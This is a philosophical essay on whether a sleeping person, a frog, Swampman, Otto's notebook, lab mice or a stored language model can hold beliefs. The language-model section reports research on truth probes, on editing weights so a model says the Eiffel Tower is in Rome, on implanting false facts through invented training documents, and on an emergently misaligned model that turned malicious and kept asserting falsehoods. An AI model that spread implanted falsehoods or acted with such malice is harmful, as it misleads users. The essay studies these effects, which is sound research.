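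But R indicated other things in those ponds just as reliably. Whenever there was a fly, there was also a small, dark, moving thing and a certain pattern of light on the frog's retina. The frog detected the fly through these, so R could equally have the function of indicating them, in which case a pellet that cast the same pattern would not mislead the frog. Dretske suggested in 1986 that an animal represents the fly itself only if it can go on learning new ways to detect flies, so that there is no complete list of the signs it relies on. Loewer replied that the list is complete when the animal dies, because it can learn no more signs.

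Fodor's own theory relies on *asymmetric dependence*. Foxes make the child think of dogs only because dogs do. If dogs stopped having this effect on her, foxes would stop too, but she could learn to recognise foxes and still recognise dogs. Applied to the frog, R means "fly" if three things are true:

1. It is a law that flies cause R.
2. Anything else that causes R does so only because flies do, and flies don't depend on it in return.
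3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of one cause having come before the other.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate earlier. Few would conclude from this that the saliva means "food".

The second condition creates a problem in the frog's case. The frog can't learn to tell flies from pellets by sight, so any change that stopped it from responding to pellets would also stop it from responding to flies. The two responses depend on each other, so on this account R means neither flies nor pellets. The same problem arises for H2O and XYZ if both liquids cause the same state in someone who can't distinguish them.

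Fodor's conditions may give R no meaning at all, because they require a basic cause on which R's other causes depend. Flies seem to set off R only because they are small, dark and moving. If we painted them white, they would no longer set it off, but pellets still would. This suggests that R means "small, dark, moving thing". But such things set off R only by casting a certain pattern on the retina. If something changed the way they looked, the pattern would still set off R without them, so by the same reasoning R means the pattern. In a real frog, many different patterns would set off R, and none of them depends on the others, so there may be no basic cause.

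Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander rely on biological functions, which they explain by natural selection. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped its owner's ancestors survive. But they look at different parts of the frog. Millikan considers the system that *uses* R to catch prey. This system helped ancestral frogs when R coincided with food, so R means that there is food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

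Neander considers the visual system that *produces* R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this system responds to small, dark, moving things, whether or not they are nutritious. Natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition that frogs never had. So for Neander, R means that there is something small, dark and moving, and the frog sees the pellet correctly, even though eating it does no good. The frog can still make mistakes on this account, as when one with a damaged thalamus tries to catch the experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander can also rule out the pattern on the retina as what R represents, because the visual system came to respond to the pattern as a means of responding to the thing that cast it, not the other way round.

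Both theories rely on the same history. Frogs that responded to small, dark, moving things got food, and natural selection favoured the whole sequence. We can't tell from this history whether to count the function of the producer or that of the user. Neander argues that her answer fits how scientists explain a frog's vision. That is a reason to prefer it when explaining vision, though perhaps not when explaining why the frog eats.

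Millikan's theory may also make the content too specific. A fly would not have helped the frog if it was infected or if a crow was standing nearby, so R might have to mean "uninfected food, with no crow about". She replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of indicating them. This seems right, but it brings her view closer to Neander's, because the content then depends partly on what the producer can detect.

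Quine's problem applies here too, since a one-second stage of a fly is also small, dark, moving and part of a meal. In The Brains Blog discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan writes that none of the existing informational or biological theories picks out content as fine-grained as we usually assume. It may not matter much if what a frog's states represent is slightly indeterminate. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it need not extend to human beliefs.

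The sleeper's belief about Denver is very different from a frog's perception of prey. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, notes that Neander restricts her theory to low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts. Also, nobody's ancestors had more children because they thought about Denver. But Millikan can explain new contents through mechanisms for learning. Natural selection may have favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise faces. When you learn your aunt's face, that mechanism acquires the function of recognising her, though she played no part in human evolution. A mechanism for learning about places might similarly have given the sleeper, during a geography lesson, a record with the function of keeping track of Denver.

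This is only a sketch, but it fits the case of a sleeping person well. A gland can have the function of secreting a hormone even when it can't secrete any, and a record could likewise have the function of representing Denver while nobody is using it. Functions also allow for mistakes, which were hard to explain by dispositions alone in the case of plus and quus.

These theories usually explain what a state refers to but not how the state presents it, so they would not distinguish wanting water from wanting H2O. An externalist could borrow that distinction from conceptual role theories, which had the opposite problem. The combination would answer much of Searle's challenge without appealing to consciousness, if one of the theories about the frog can be made to work for people.

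### The man from the swamp

In 1987, Davidson described a case that is awkward for any theory that makes mental content depend on the past. Particles in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his wife and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices. But Swampman's parts have no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's account they have no functions, and nothing in his head is about anything. Davidson's own theory of content, which is historical but not biological, has the same consequence.

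Many philosophers find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal poll of colleagues in which this case was the most important factor keeping them from accepting biological theories of content.

Suppose the swamp instead produces a sleeping copy of our sleeper. If someone woke the copy and asked him for the capital of Colorado, he would immediately say "Denver". On Searle's account, he already seems to have that belief while asleep, since his brain can cause the same conscious thoughts as the original's.

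But it is hard to say which city he would be thinking about. His brain matches both that of the man on Earth and that of the twin who learned about the other Denver, and he has never had anything to do with either place. If the twins have different beliefs, he can't share both sets, and there seems to be no reason to attribute one to him rather than the other. This weakens the intuition that he believes what the sleeper believes, although he might still have thoughts that don't depend on a particular city or liquid, such as that something is round.

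Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. People in 1700 would have called XYZ "water" if shown a glass of it, but they would have been wrong, because water has a nature they hadn't yet discovered. Belief may also have a hidden nature, which is a kind of history. Biologists already classify some things by their history. For example, looking like a mare's foals doesn't make an animal her offspring.

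Dretske gives a more everyday example. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, but the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in the tank. Dretske thinks we would be wrong to call the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything.

The comparison with water is not entirely convincing. Chemists found that the structure of H2O explains how water behaves, whereas the structure of Swampman's brain explains his behaviour just as well as Davidson's brain explains Davidson's. Defenders need a separate reason to think history is essential to belief. Their best one is that a state can misrepresent something only if it is supposed to do something, and they think history determines what that is. Bence Nanay instead defines a trait's function roughly as what would contribute to the organism's fitness. If his definition works,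 Swampman's states could have functions from the moment he exists.

David Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have beliefs, but says that his own theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. Schulte objects that someone who admits this possibility can't claim to have reduced belief to a kind of history. This seems a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the sleeper's belief consists in, because if a creature without a past could have the same sort of belief, believing can't consist in having the right past.

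If consciousness depends only on what happens inside someone, Swampman will have a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato. It will then seem to him that something is red, and that seems to be a state with content. Dretske denies that Swampman is conscious, while Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious creature must have intentional states. Searle could fairly say that both answers are hard to believe.

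### The address in the notebook

The outside facts in the examples so far have mostly been about the past, but Clark and Chalmers argue that part of a belief can be outside a person's head at the moment he has it. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought of it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

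Clark and Chalmers say that Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. The entry did for him what Inga's memory did for her. They mention four features that make this so clear in his case:

1. He rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts it automatically when he reads it.
4. He consciously accepted it in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

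They are less sure that the fourth is necessary, since a person might acquire beliefs without ever having consciously accepted them.

Twin Otto has a brain just like Otto's, but some time ago he wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. According to Clark and Chalmers, he believes that the museum is on 51st Street. The two Ottos walk to different places, whereas Putnam's twins behave alike, so the objection that the outside fact makes no difference to behavior doesn't apply to the Ottos.

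One could object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads the entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation takes "one step too many". We don't explain Inga's walk to the museum by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted her memory. Otto uses his notebook so constantly that we would have to mention it when explaining nearly everything he does, and mentioning it would add nothing to those explanations.

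Sometimes, though, we have to mention the notebook to explain what Otto is doing, as when he stands on the pavement patting his pockets. Clark and Chalmers could reply that we also mention Inga's memory when it fails, as when she stands on the same pavement trying to remember the street. The cases are still not quite alike, because Otto has to find the page and read it every time, but they think that a difference in how someone retrieves information doesn't settle whether he believes it.

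Clark and Chalmers use sleep to answer another worry. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but surely his belief doesn't disappear each time. They point out that we don't say Inga's belief has disappeared when she is asleep or drunk. It matters only that the information is easily available when she needs it.

"The Extended Mind" doesn't discuss Otto asleep, but the same should apply to him. While he sleeps, his notebook is on the table. He will pick it up when he gets dressed and follow its entry to the museum on 53rd Street. If Inga believes in her sleep that the museum is on 53rd Street, so does Otto. Twin Otto, asleep in a matching bedroom with a matching brain, believes something else, and the only relevant difference between them that night is what is written in their notebooks.

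If a burglar takes Otto's notebook while he sleeps and returns it before he wakes, Otto's belief presumably survives, as Inga's would survive an evening's drinking. If the burglar keeps the notebook, Otto loses the belief without waking up, much as Inga might if a small stroke destroyed her memory of the address. If the burglar instead changes "53rd" to "51st", it is less clear what Otto believes. He never accepted the new entry, so it fails the fourth condition, but he will act on it in the morning just as he would have acted on the old one.

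The Connection Principle doesn't obviously exclude the notebook. Clark and Chalmers observe that if a belief only has to be available to consciousness, both Otto's entry and Inga's memory qualify. This doesn't turn every almanac into a belief, because the sleeper's neighbour has never accepted the almanac's claim about Denver and doesn't rely on it.

Searle's seventh step excludes the notebook because it requires a feature of the *brain* that can cause the conscious thought. He could defend this restriction by saying that ink has only the meaning people give it. The marks "53rd Street" are about a street because Otto and others read them that way, whereas nobody has to read Inga's neurons. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain what makes her neurons about 53rd Street.

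## Memories in a sleeping mouse

Neuroscientists can now find some of the cells that a particular memory depends on and make them fire, though nobody can read the address on 53rd Street in Inga's brain as anyone can in Otto's notebook. Most of this work has been done in mice. A mouse can learn that a certain box is dangerous, and it still knows this after sleeping. If Searle is right that there is only neurophysiology in the sleeping man, we may learn from experiments on mice what kind of neurophysiology to look for.

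### Marking the cells

A *memory trace*, or *engram*, is the lasting physical change in the brain that lets an animal later recall an experience. The German biologist Richard Semon wrote about engrams in 1904, when he could only infer that they existed. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* uses a modern definition from the neuroscientists Josselyn and Tonegawa, in which engram cells are active when an animal learns something, become active again when the animal recalls it, and are specific to that experience.

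To find them, researchers use a gene called *c-fos*, which neurons switch on when they have been very active. They alter mice so that any cell in a chosen region that switches on *c-fos* also makes a protein sensitive to blue light. The drug doxycycline stops cells from making the protein, so the researchers withdraw it about a day before the mouse learns something and give it again afterwards. The cells that were active in between now carry the protein and will fire whenever the researchers shine blue light on them. Some of these cells probably have nothing to do with the lesson, because the drug is withdrawn for so long.

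Researchers usually train a mouse by shocking its feet in an unfamiliar box. Frightened mice freeze, so if the mouse freezes when it returns to the box, the researchers conclude that it remembers. The test is indirect, because a mouse might remember a box without being afraid of it. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, mice froze when light activated cells that had been active during the shock or while the mouse was freezing. Activating cells from the minutes before the shock had no such effect. Those cells may have played no part in the memory, or they may have belonged to a memory of the box that wasn't frightening.

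### A fear the mice had apparently lost

In an experiment published in 2015, an American team gave mice shocks in a box and then injected eight of them with anisomycin, which stops cells from making new proteins. Ten others received salt water. The next day, the salt-water mice froze when they returned to the box, but the drugged mice froze much less, apparently because the drug had made them forget.

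A day later, the team put all the mice in a different box and switched the blue light on and off every three minutes. Neither group froze while the light was off, but both froze equally while it was on. On the third day, the drugged mice went back to the box where they had received the shocks, and again they froze much less than the others.

The team also marked cells in eight mice that visited the box without receiving a shock. Light on those cells didn't make the mice freeze, which suggests that the light itself wasn't frightening. In another test, the team suppressed part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, during the lesson. Light on the marked cells later had no effect, presumably because the mice had never formed the memory.

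The team also found that in the salt-water mice, but not the drugged mice, the marked cells had stronger connections than their neighbours and more of the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals. But in both groups, marked cells in one part of the hippocampus were especially likely to connect to marked cells in the next part. The team suggested that this pattern of connections may store the memory, and that strengthening the connections lets ordinary cues, such as the sight of the box, activate it.

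If that is right, the drugged mice had something like the blocked states Searle needs for his water-seekers. A drugged mouse in the box where it had received the shocks might behave much like a mouse that had never had a shock, but their brains differed in a way that could affect their behavior.

Another part of the experiment makes it less likely that the light revived only a general fear with no connection to any box. The team marked the cells that were active while 22 mice explored a harmless box, and gave half the mice anisomycin. They later gave the mice shocks somewhere else while light activated those cells. Both groups then froze in the harmless box, but not in a third box. So the cells had some special connection with the harmless box, even in mice that had received the drug.

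*Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* reports a similar result for memories of other mice. The test mice met one unfamiliar mouse and, two days later, another. The researchers kept the test mice awake for six hours after each meeting. When the test mice later met both again, they showed no preference. A mouse normally explores a stranger more than an acquaintance, so they seemed to recognise neither or both. If light had first activated the cells from one of the meetings, they spent more time exploring the mouse from the *other* meeting. This is hard to explain unless the light revived something specific to one mouse.

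### A lesson during sleep

In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells*, De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015) changed what mice would do by stimulating their brains while they slept. The mice were awake when the researchers tested their memories.

The experiment relies on *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, which neuroscientists call the cell's place field. Place cells also fire during sleep. The researchers found a place cell in each of five mice and let the mouse fall asleep in its own cage. For an hour, whenever a computer detected the cell firing, it stimulated a bundle of nerve fibres whose stimulation is rewarding. Mice will spend most of their time poking their noses into a hole to get this stimulation. Each mouse received about 570 stimulations in slow-wave sleep,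 the deepest kind, and about eleven in REM sleep, when people most often have vivid dreams. The stimulation didn't wake them.

The researchers then returned each mouse to the arena for one-minute trials, each starting from a different point at the edge. The mice spent four to five times as long in the place field as before, and they reached it sooner. The preference seemed to be fading by the third and fourth trials, as one would expect if the mice found no reward there.

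The experiment was small. The team implanted electrodes in forty mice but excluded 24 because it couldn't find a suitable cell in them, and another four because the stimulation wasn't rewarding. The researchers also knew which treatment each mouse had received, which can bias results. However, five mice that received the stimulation while awake developed a preference of about the same size. In two mice, the stimulation during sleep wasn't rewarding, and they developed no preference.

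So a mouse can wake up drawn to a place where nothing good has ever happened to it. By the end of the hour, while the mouse was still asleep, its brain had changed in a way that would send it there, as if someone had written a new address in Otto's notebook overnight.

De Lavilléon and colleagues conclude that place cells carry the same information about places during sleep as during waking. Their result doesn't require the cell's firing to represent anything during sleep, though their interpretation is a natural one. Suppose an electrician wires a doorbell to a lamp at night, and the bell rings while he handles the wires, though nobody is at the door. In the morning a visitor presses the button, and the lamp comes on. The stimulation may similarly have connected the place cell to whatever makes a mouse approach things, and this connection may have affected the mouse's behavior only when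 it was awake and the cell fired in its usual place.

### What replay can and can't explain

*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes how Wilson and McNaughton recorded from 50 to 100 place cells at a time while rats looked for food on a circular platform and while they slept before and afterwards. Pairs of cells that fired together on the platform tended to fire together in the sleep that followed. Neuroscientists call this *replay*. Much of it happens during *ripples*, bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus that last about a tenth of a second. According to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, rodents remember places much less well if researchers disrupt these ripples during sleep after training.

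One might therefore suggest that the sleeping man believes Denver is the capital because his brain replays something about Denver during the night. Niediek, Reber and colleagues looked for replay in 17 people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor their seizures (*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 2026). Some neurons in the human temporal lobe respond to one particular person or thing, whether the patient sees a picture or the written name. One patient had a neuron that responded to Professor Elger, who co-wrote the paper.

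In the evening, each patient learned a story built around six to twelve pictures, chosen because some of the patient's neurons responded to them. The researchers recorded from 1,415 single neurons or small groups of neurons overnight, and 86 of these responded selectively to both a picture and its name. During slow-wave sleep, neurons that responded to things in the story became active again, often together and especially during ripples. In the hippocampus, such neurons fired on average about twice a second in slow-wave sleep, not significantly less than when the patients were awake.

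However, the neurons did not fire in the order of events in the story. In the morning, the patients still put about 94 per cent of the items in the right order, so the order of the replay apparently wasn't what stored the order of events overnight.

A simpler reason not to identify a belief with replay is that a ripple lasts only a tenth of a second, and the sleeping man still believes that Denver is the capital between ripples. Replay also isn't limited to memories of facts or places. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* reports replay in another part of the brain, the striatum, after mice had learned a skill.

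Replay, like the geography lesson, is more plausibly a cause of a lasting memory than what the memory consists in. In *Transient reactivation of small ensembles of adult-born neurons during REM sleep*, Srinivasan, Koyanagi and colleagues (2025) marked a few young neurons, about two or three per mouse on average, that were active while the mice explored a box. The mice then received shocks there. When these neurons were silenced during later REM sleep in 14 mice, those mice froze less in the box than 15 mice without the light-sensitive protein used for silencing. Silencing the neurons during the memory test had no significant effect. The mice seem to have needed those neurons to form a lasting memory, but not to recall it.

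### Margins and words

These experiments support the idea that a memory depends on a lasting physical difference in the brain, one that researchers can alter while an animal sleeps and that affects its later behavior. They don't settle whether that difference represents anything during sleep.

Bruce Bridgeman suggested that the brain constructs aspectual shape when it retrieves a memory, as a computer adds margins and paragraphs when it displays a file. He was more sceptical about intentionality than Searle was. He thought that wherever we look for it in the brain we find only neurons, and he predicted in 1990 that intentionality would "evaporate in the twenty-first century".

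A working computer can display a file with wide or narrow margins, because the program sets them, but it can't display the word "Denver" as "Boulder", because the words depend on the file. The question is whether thinking of the city *as Denver* is more like a margin or a word. A historian might recall the capital of Colorado as the city of the 1908 Democratic convention, but the sleeper can't. If both men retrieve memories in the same way, this difference must depend on what their brains have stored.

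Bridgeman could still be right that nothing in the stored memory resembles an aspect. When a computer compresses a photograph of a dog, it stores numbers that a program can use to reconstruct the picture. No part of the file looks like a dog, and the wrong program might turn it into noise.

The sleeper's brain already contains most of what it will use to turn the trace into a thought after he wakes. The trace and the means of retrieving it may already determine that he will think of the city as Denver, even if his brain constructs the thought only when someone asks him. Someone who believes in stored representations could say that this is enough for the trace to have content now, while Searle would call it a capacity to produce content. Experiments with light could not easily decide between these views, because both sides expect the same cells to produce the same behaviour.

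Some philosophers of memory have recently defended *trace minimalism*, a view close to Bridgeman's. They point out that people who remember an event often supply details they never stored. A woman who remembers a childhood birthday may picture candles on the cake because birthday cakes usually have them. Minimalists infer that a trace only has to link the memory causally to the original experience. It need not store a description of the event, because the brain can construct the content during recall, with help from general knowledge.

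This may be a good account of remembering a birthday, but it explains less about the sleeper's beliefs. The woman can add the candles only because she already believes that birthday cakes have candles, and she believed this while she was asleep too. The belief that Denver is the capital of Colorado is the same kind of general knowledge. If the brain constructs memories out of such beliefs, we still need to know what makes it true that the person has them.

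### Whether dreamless sleep is unconscious

Searle stipulates that his sleeper is unconscious, but real sleepers may be conscious. Thompson (2015), in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, describes the default view that consciousness disappears in dreamless sleep. He explains that scientists have accepted this view partly because people tend to report brief fragments of thought or nothing at all when they are woken from slow-wave sleep and asked what was going through their minds. But they may have had experiences and forgotten them.

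Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016), in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?*, argue that the default view is too simple. They define a dream as a hallucination of being in a scene, so a sleeper who has a single image, a passing thought or a sensation in the leg is having an experience without dreaming. When researchers wake people from the middle and deep stages of non-REM sleep, about a third say they were dreaming and about a third say they were not. The rest say they were dreaming but can't remember anything about it. Windt and colleagues suspect that some of this last group had an experience with almost no content, rather than a dream they have forgotten.

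Windt and colleagues also cite experienced meditators, who sometimes report being aware during sleep without thoughts or images, and a patient who stood up in bed during deep sleep and raised his arm. He later said he had been trying to hold up a collapsing roof. None of this shows that people are conscious all night, and Windt and colleagues say it is an open question whether sleep includes periods of complete unconsciousness.

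The later recordings from patients with epilepsy don't show whether the patient has a faint thought of Professor Elger or experiences nothing when the neuron for him fires in slow-wave sleep.

The puzzle about the sleeper would remain even if he were conscious. If he and his neighbour both felt the same vague warmth at three o'clock, that sensation couldn't explain why their beliefs differ.

Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness might reply that neither man could have beliefs without at least faint awareness, even if that awareness doesn't determine what he believes. Deep anaesthesia is a better test of this than sleep. In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient's body and stop his circulation for a while, and his brain shows no measurable electrical activity. It is very hard to believe he has even a faint experience then, and his neurons can't be replaying anything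 about Denver. But if the operation goes well, he will still know the capital of Colorado when he recovers.

Nobody taught him anything while his brain was silent, but his brain kept physical structure, perhaps including patterns of connections like those that survived in the drugged mice. This suggests that he had the belief throughout the operation, though one could say that he stopped believing it when his brain fell silent and started again as it warmed up. If he had the belief throughout, neither present experience nor present neural firing can be necessary for it.

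## A language model that is not running

The patient on the operating table seems to keep his beliefs while his brain is inactive, because its structure survives. A language model can be inactive for much longer. Suppose an engineer trains one, saves it to a disk and puts the disk in a drawer. If she loads the file onto a suitable computer next month and types "The capital of Colorado is", the computer will print "Denver". While the disk is in the drawer, does anything in there believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado?

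Most people would say that a language model has no beliefs when it is not running, and many would say it has none when it is running either. But it is harder than it looks to give a reason for denying beliefs to a model that is not running that doesn't also apply to a sleeping person.

### What is on the disk

The file consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, often billions of them. To use them, a computer splits the typed text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then changes these lists in a series of stages called layers. In each layer, the list for each token takes in information from the tokens before it, so the list for "Colorado" can come to reflect the earlier word "capital". Each list then passes separately through a small network (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). After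 the last layer, the list for the final token yields a probability for every possible next token. "Denver" should get a high probability. The computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The numbers in these changing lists are called *activations*, and the weights determine how much each activation contributes to later ones. If an activation is 2 and the weight on one of its connections is 3, it adds 6 to a later number. Each new text produces new activations but leaves the weights unchanged. During training, a program set the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with how real passages continued, and adjusting the weights a little each time to make the real continuation more probable.

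A disk in a drawer holds a model's weights but no activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's standing beliefs would be in its weights and its occurrent thoughts in its activations. He says that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep, which is almost the same example as Searle's.

The stored model resembles the sleeper in one important respect, since each is already in a state that explains its later answers. Suppose the engineer has a second disk, with a model that was trained on atlases that all contain the same misprint and that outputs "Boulder". The two disks already differ in the drawer, and this difference explains why the computer will print different cities when it runs them next month. Similarly, something in the brains of the sleeper and his neighbour explains why they give different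 answers at breakfast.

But the sleeper's brain also contains the machinery that will use whatever he has stored, whereas the file on the disk needs a computer to run it. In that respect, the file is arguably more like a recipe for bleach than a frozen bottle of it. The weights are used more directly than a recipe, though, because the computer multiplies by a copy of them every time it produces a word. Still, the engineer could copy the file onto a thousand disks, and it would be strange to say that she had created a thousand believers.

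The sleeper also keeps what he learned while awake. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that users mostly deal with models whose weights no longer change. If a user types that Colorado has moved its capital to Pueblo, the model may output "Pueblo" for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation will start from the same weights, without the news. A man who heard the news from a friend at lunch would normally still believe it after a nap.

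### Three candidates for the believer

If a language model has beliefs, we need to decide what has them. The stored weights are the obvious candidate, because they remain when nothing is running. But a company can use the same weights for many conversations at once. One user may have told the model about Pueblo while another hasn't, and a third may have asked it to talk like Aristotle, so it will output that the Sun goes round the Earth. If the weights believed everything they could lead a computer to output, they would believe all of this. Searle's account had the same problem with the neighbour and the almanac.

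A single conversation is more consistent, because it combines the weights with one particular text. But when the user goes to lunch, the computation stops, and only the weights and a transcript remain. The transcript is rather like Otto's notebook. If someone changed "Pueblo" to "Boulder" in it over lunch, the model would probably output "Boulder" in the afternoon. So we can ask what a paused conversation believes, just as we can ask what a person believes during dreamless sleep.

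The remaining candidate is the character the model plays. Companies usually train a model to play a helpful assistant, but users can ask it to play someone else. Hamlet believes his uncle killed his father, and nobody looks for this belief in the actor's brain. Perhaps "the assistant believes that Denver is the capital" is true in the same way, as a claim about a character.

The choice of candidate makes little difference for an ordinary question about Colorado, since the weights, the conversation and the assistant all support the answer "Denver". They support different answers when the model plays someone who was wrong about something.

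### Darwin and the aether

Researchers use a *probe* to look for beliefs in a model. A probe is a small separate program meant to detect from the activations whether the model treats a statement as true. To make one, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations at the end of each, and look for a rule that separates the two groups. In a toy model with only two activations, true statements might produce (3, 1) and (4, 2), and false ones (1, 3) and (2, 5). Subtracting the second number from the first gives a positive result for the true statements and a negative one for the false. A real model has thousands of activations for each token, and the probe gives each activation its own weight.

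A probe is the closest existing thing to Searle's brain-o-scope, but it reads activations, and a model stored on disk has none. Researchers must first run a statement through the model, which is like waking the sleeper to ask him. At best, the probe then detects something like an occurrent thought, from which they can infer a standing belief.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to test whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that figure's beliefs as true. They chose ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people from various periods. For each character they generated 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They trained their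 probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

Their main model was Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. When they simply told it to play a character, it identified itself as that character every time they asked. Training it on 300 answers written in character raised the average score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. In another test, they started the model's reply with one of these beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The trained model stood by the belief in 14 per cent of cases.

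More thorough training used a written account of the character's outlook, then self-descriptions in the character's voice. This raised the score by 0.12, and the model now maintained the beliefs in 62 per cent of cases. For comparison, the researchers tested a model with *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had made it malicious much more widely. Its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them rose by 0.28, and it maintained 218 of 390 false claims on various subjects, or 56 per cent.

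Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow. On this reading, Darwin's belief in the aether belongs to the character, as Hamlet's beliefs do, and the model itself hardly changes. But role-play had some effect on the activations. For all 15 characters, it lowered the scores of falsehoods the character would have accepted less than the scores of falsehoods the character would have rejected, whether the researchers used instructions or the simpler training. So the activations seem to reflect what Darwin would have said as well as what is true. Perhaps we should expect this even if the model is only playing Darwin, because playing him well requires representing what he would have said.

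The thoroughly trained model is harder to classify. It stood by its falsehoods slightly more often than the misaligned model did, although its probe scores had moved less than half as far. Schwitzgebel would presumably give more weight to what the model is disposed to do, while someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations might trust the probe. More measurements won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what a belief is.

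### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Editing comes closer than probing to the disk itself, because it changes the weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's record that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which happens to be one of Searle's own examples of a belief. Chalmers describes how they found the place to edit:

1. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it output "Paris".
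2. They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer did.
3. They put the original activations back in one place at a time, to see which ones restored "Paris". Apart from activations just before the output, those in a certain middle layer mattered most.

Researchers can then adjust the weights in that layer until the model outputs "Rome". The edited model also tells people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, although nobody trained it to give that advice. If the engineer put a disk with the edited weights back in the drawer, it would differ from the old disk in a way that could change the advice the model gives when someone next runs it.

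Editing a language model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome seems to change something narrower than a belief, perhaps what the model outputs after certain words. When researchers gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not output "The Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would have no trouble completing that sentence. People do sometimes remember things in one direction only, as when a student can translate a word from Latin but not into it, but the student would still recognise the Latin word if someone showed it to her.

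Later researchers have implanted false facts by training models on invented documents that treat the falsehoods as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a standard probe classed many of these falsehoods with known truths. The paper also describes a stricter test, which looks for a single rule that marks the implanted facts as false and ordinary truths as true. If such a rule exists, the model's activations still distinguish implanted facts from those it learned in the usual way. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, researchers have found that implanted facts can behave much like genuine knowledge but remain brittle when they contradict basic facts about the world.

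### True, or only widely believed

Sturgeon and colleagues admit that their probes may respond to something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. So the problem of determinate content also affects the design of experiments.

To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties will go along with truth in any such collection. The true statements will also be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe that gives a high score to "Denver is the capital of Colorado" could be responding to any of these. To tell them apart, researchers need statements for which they differ:

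| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Often written as fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver is the capital of Colorado | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | Yes |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | No | Not any more | Yes, in old books |
| 4,817 plus 2,396 is 7,213 | Yes | Hardly anyone has considered it | No |

Some probes fail much simpler tests. Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that was over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. Its makers had trained it on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but not on negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance, so the probe had not been detecting truth.

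Another test uses statements that are neither true nor false, such as a claim about the name of an invented country's capital. A good probe should be able to give neither verdict, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many probes confidently label such statements true or false. Only one of the probes it compares, which was designed to allow a third answer, worked across different kinds of data and also passed a causal test.

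A model's activations may contain information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations that a probe reads and seeing whether the output changes to match. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using those activations as a belief about umbrellas. If it still recommends the umbrella but phrases the advice more awkwardly, the activations may have had more to do with what people usually write.

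These tests can distinguish "true" from "widely believed", but even a perfect truth probe would not show that the model's state is about Denver. The pairing that put Napoleon in place of hydrogen left every sentence's truth value unchanged, so a probe that detects only truth values could not rule it out.

### When an internal state would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a state in a language model a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

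- *Accuracy*: the state should mostly match the facts on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
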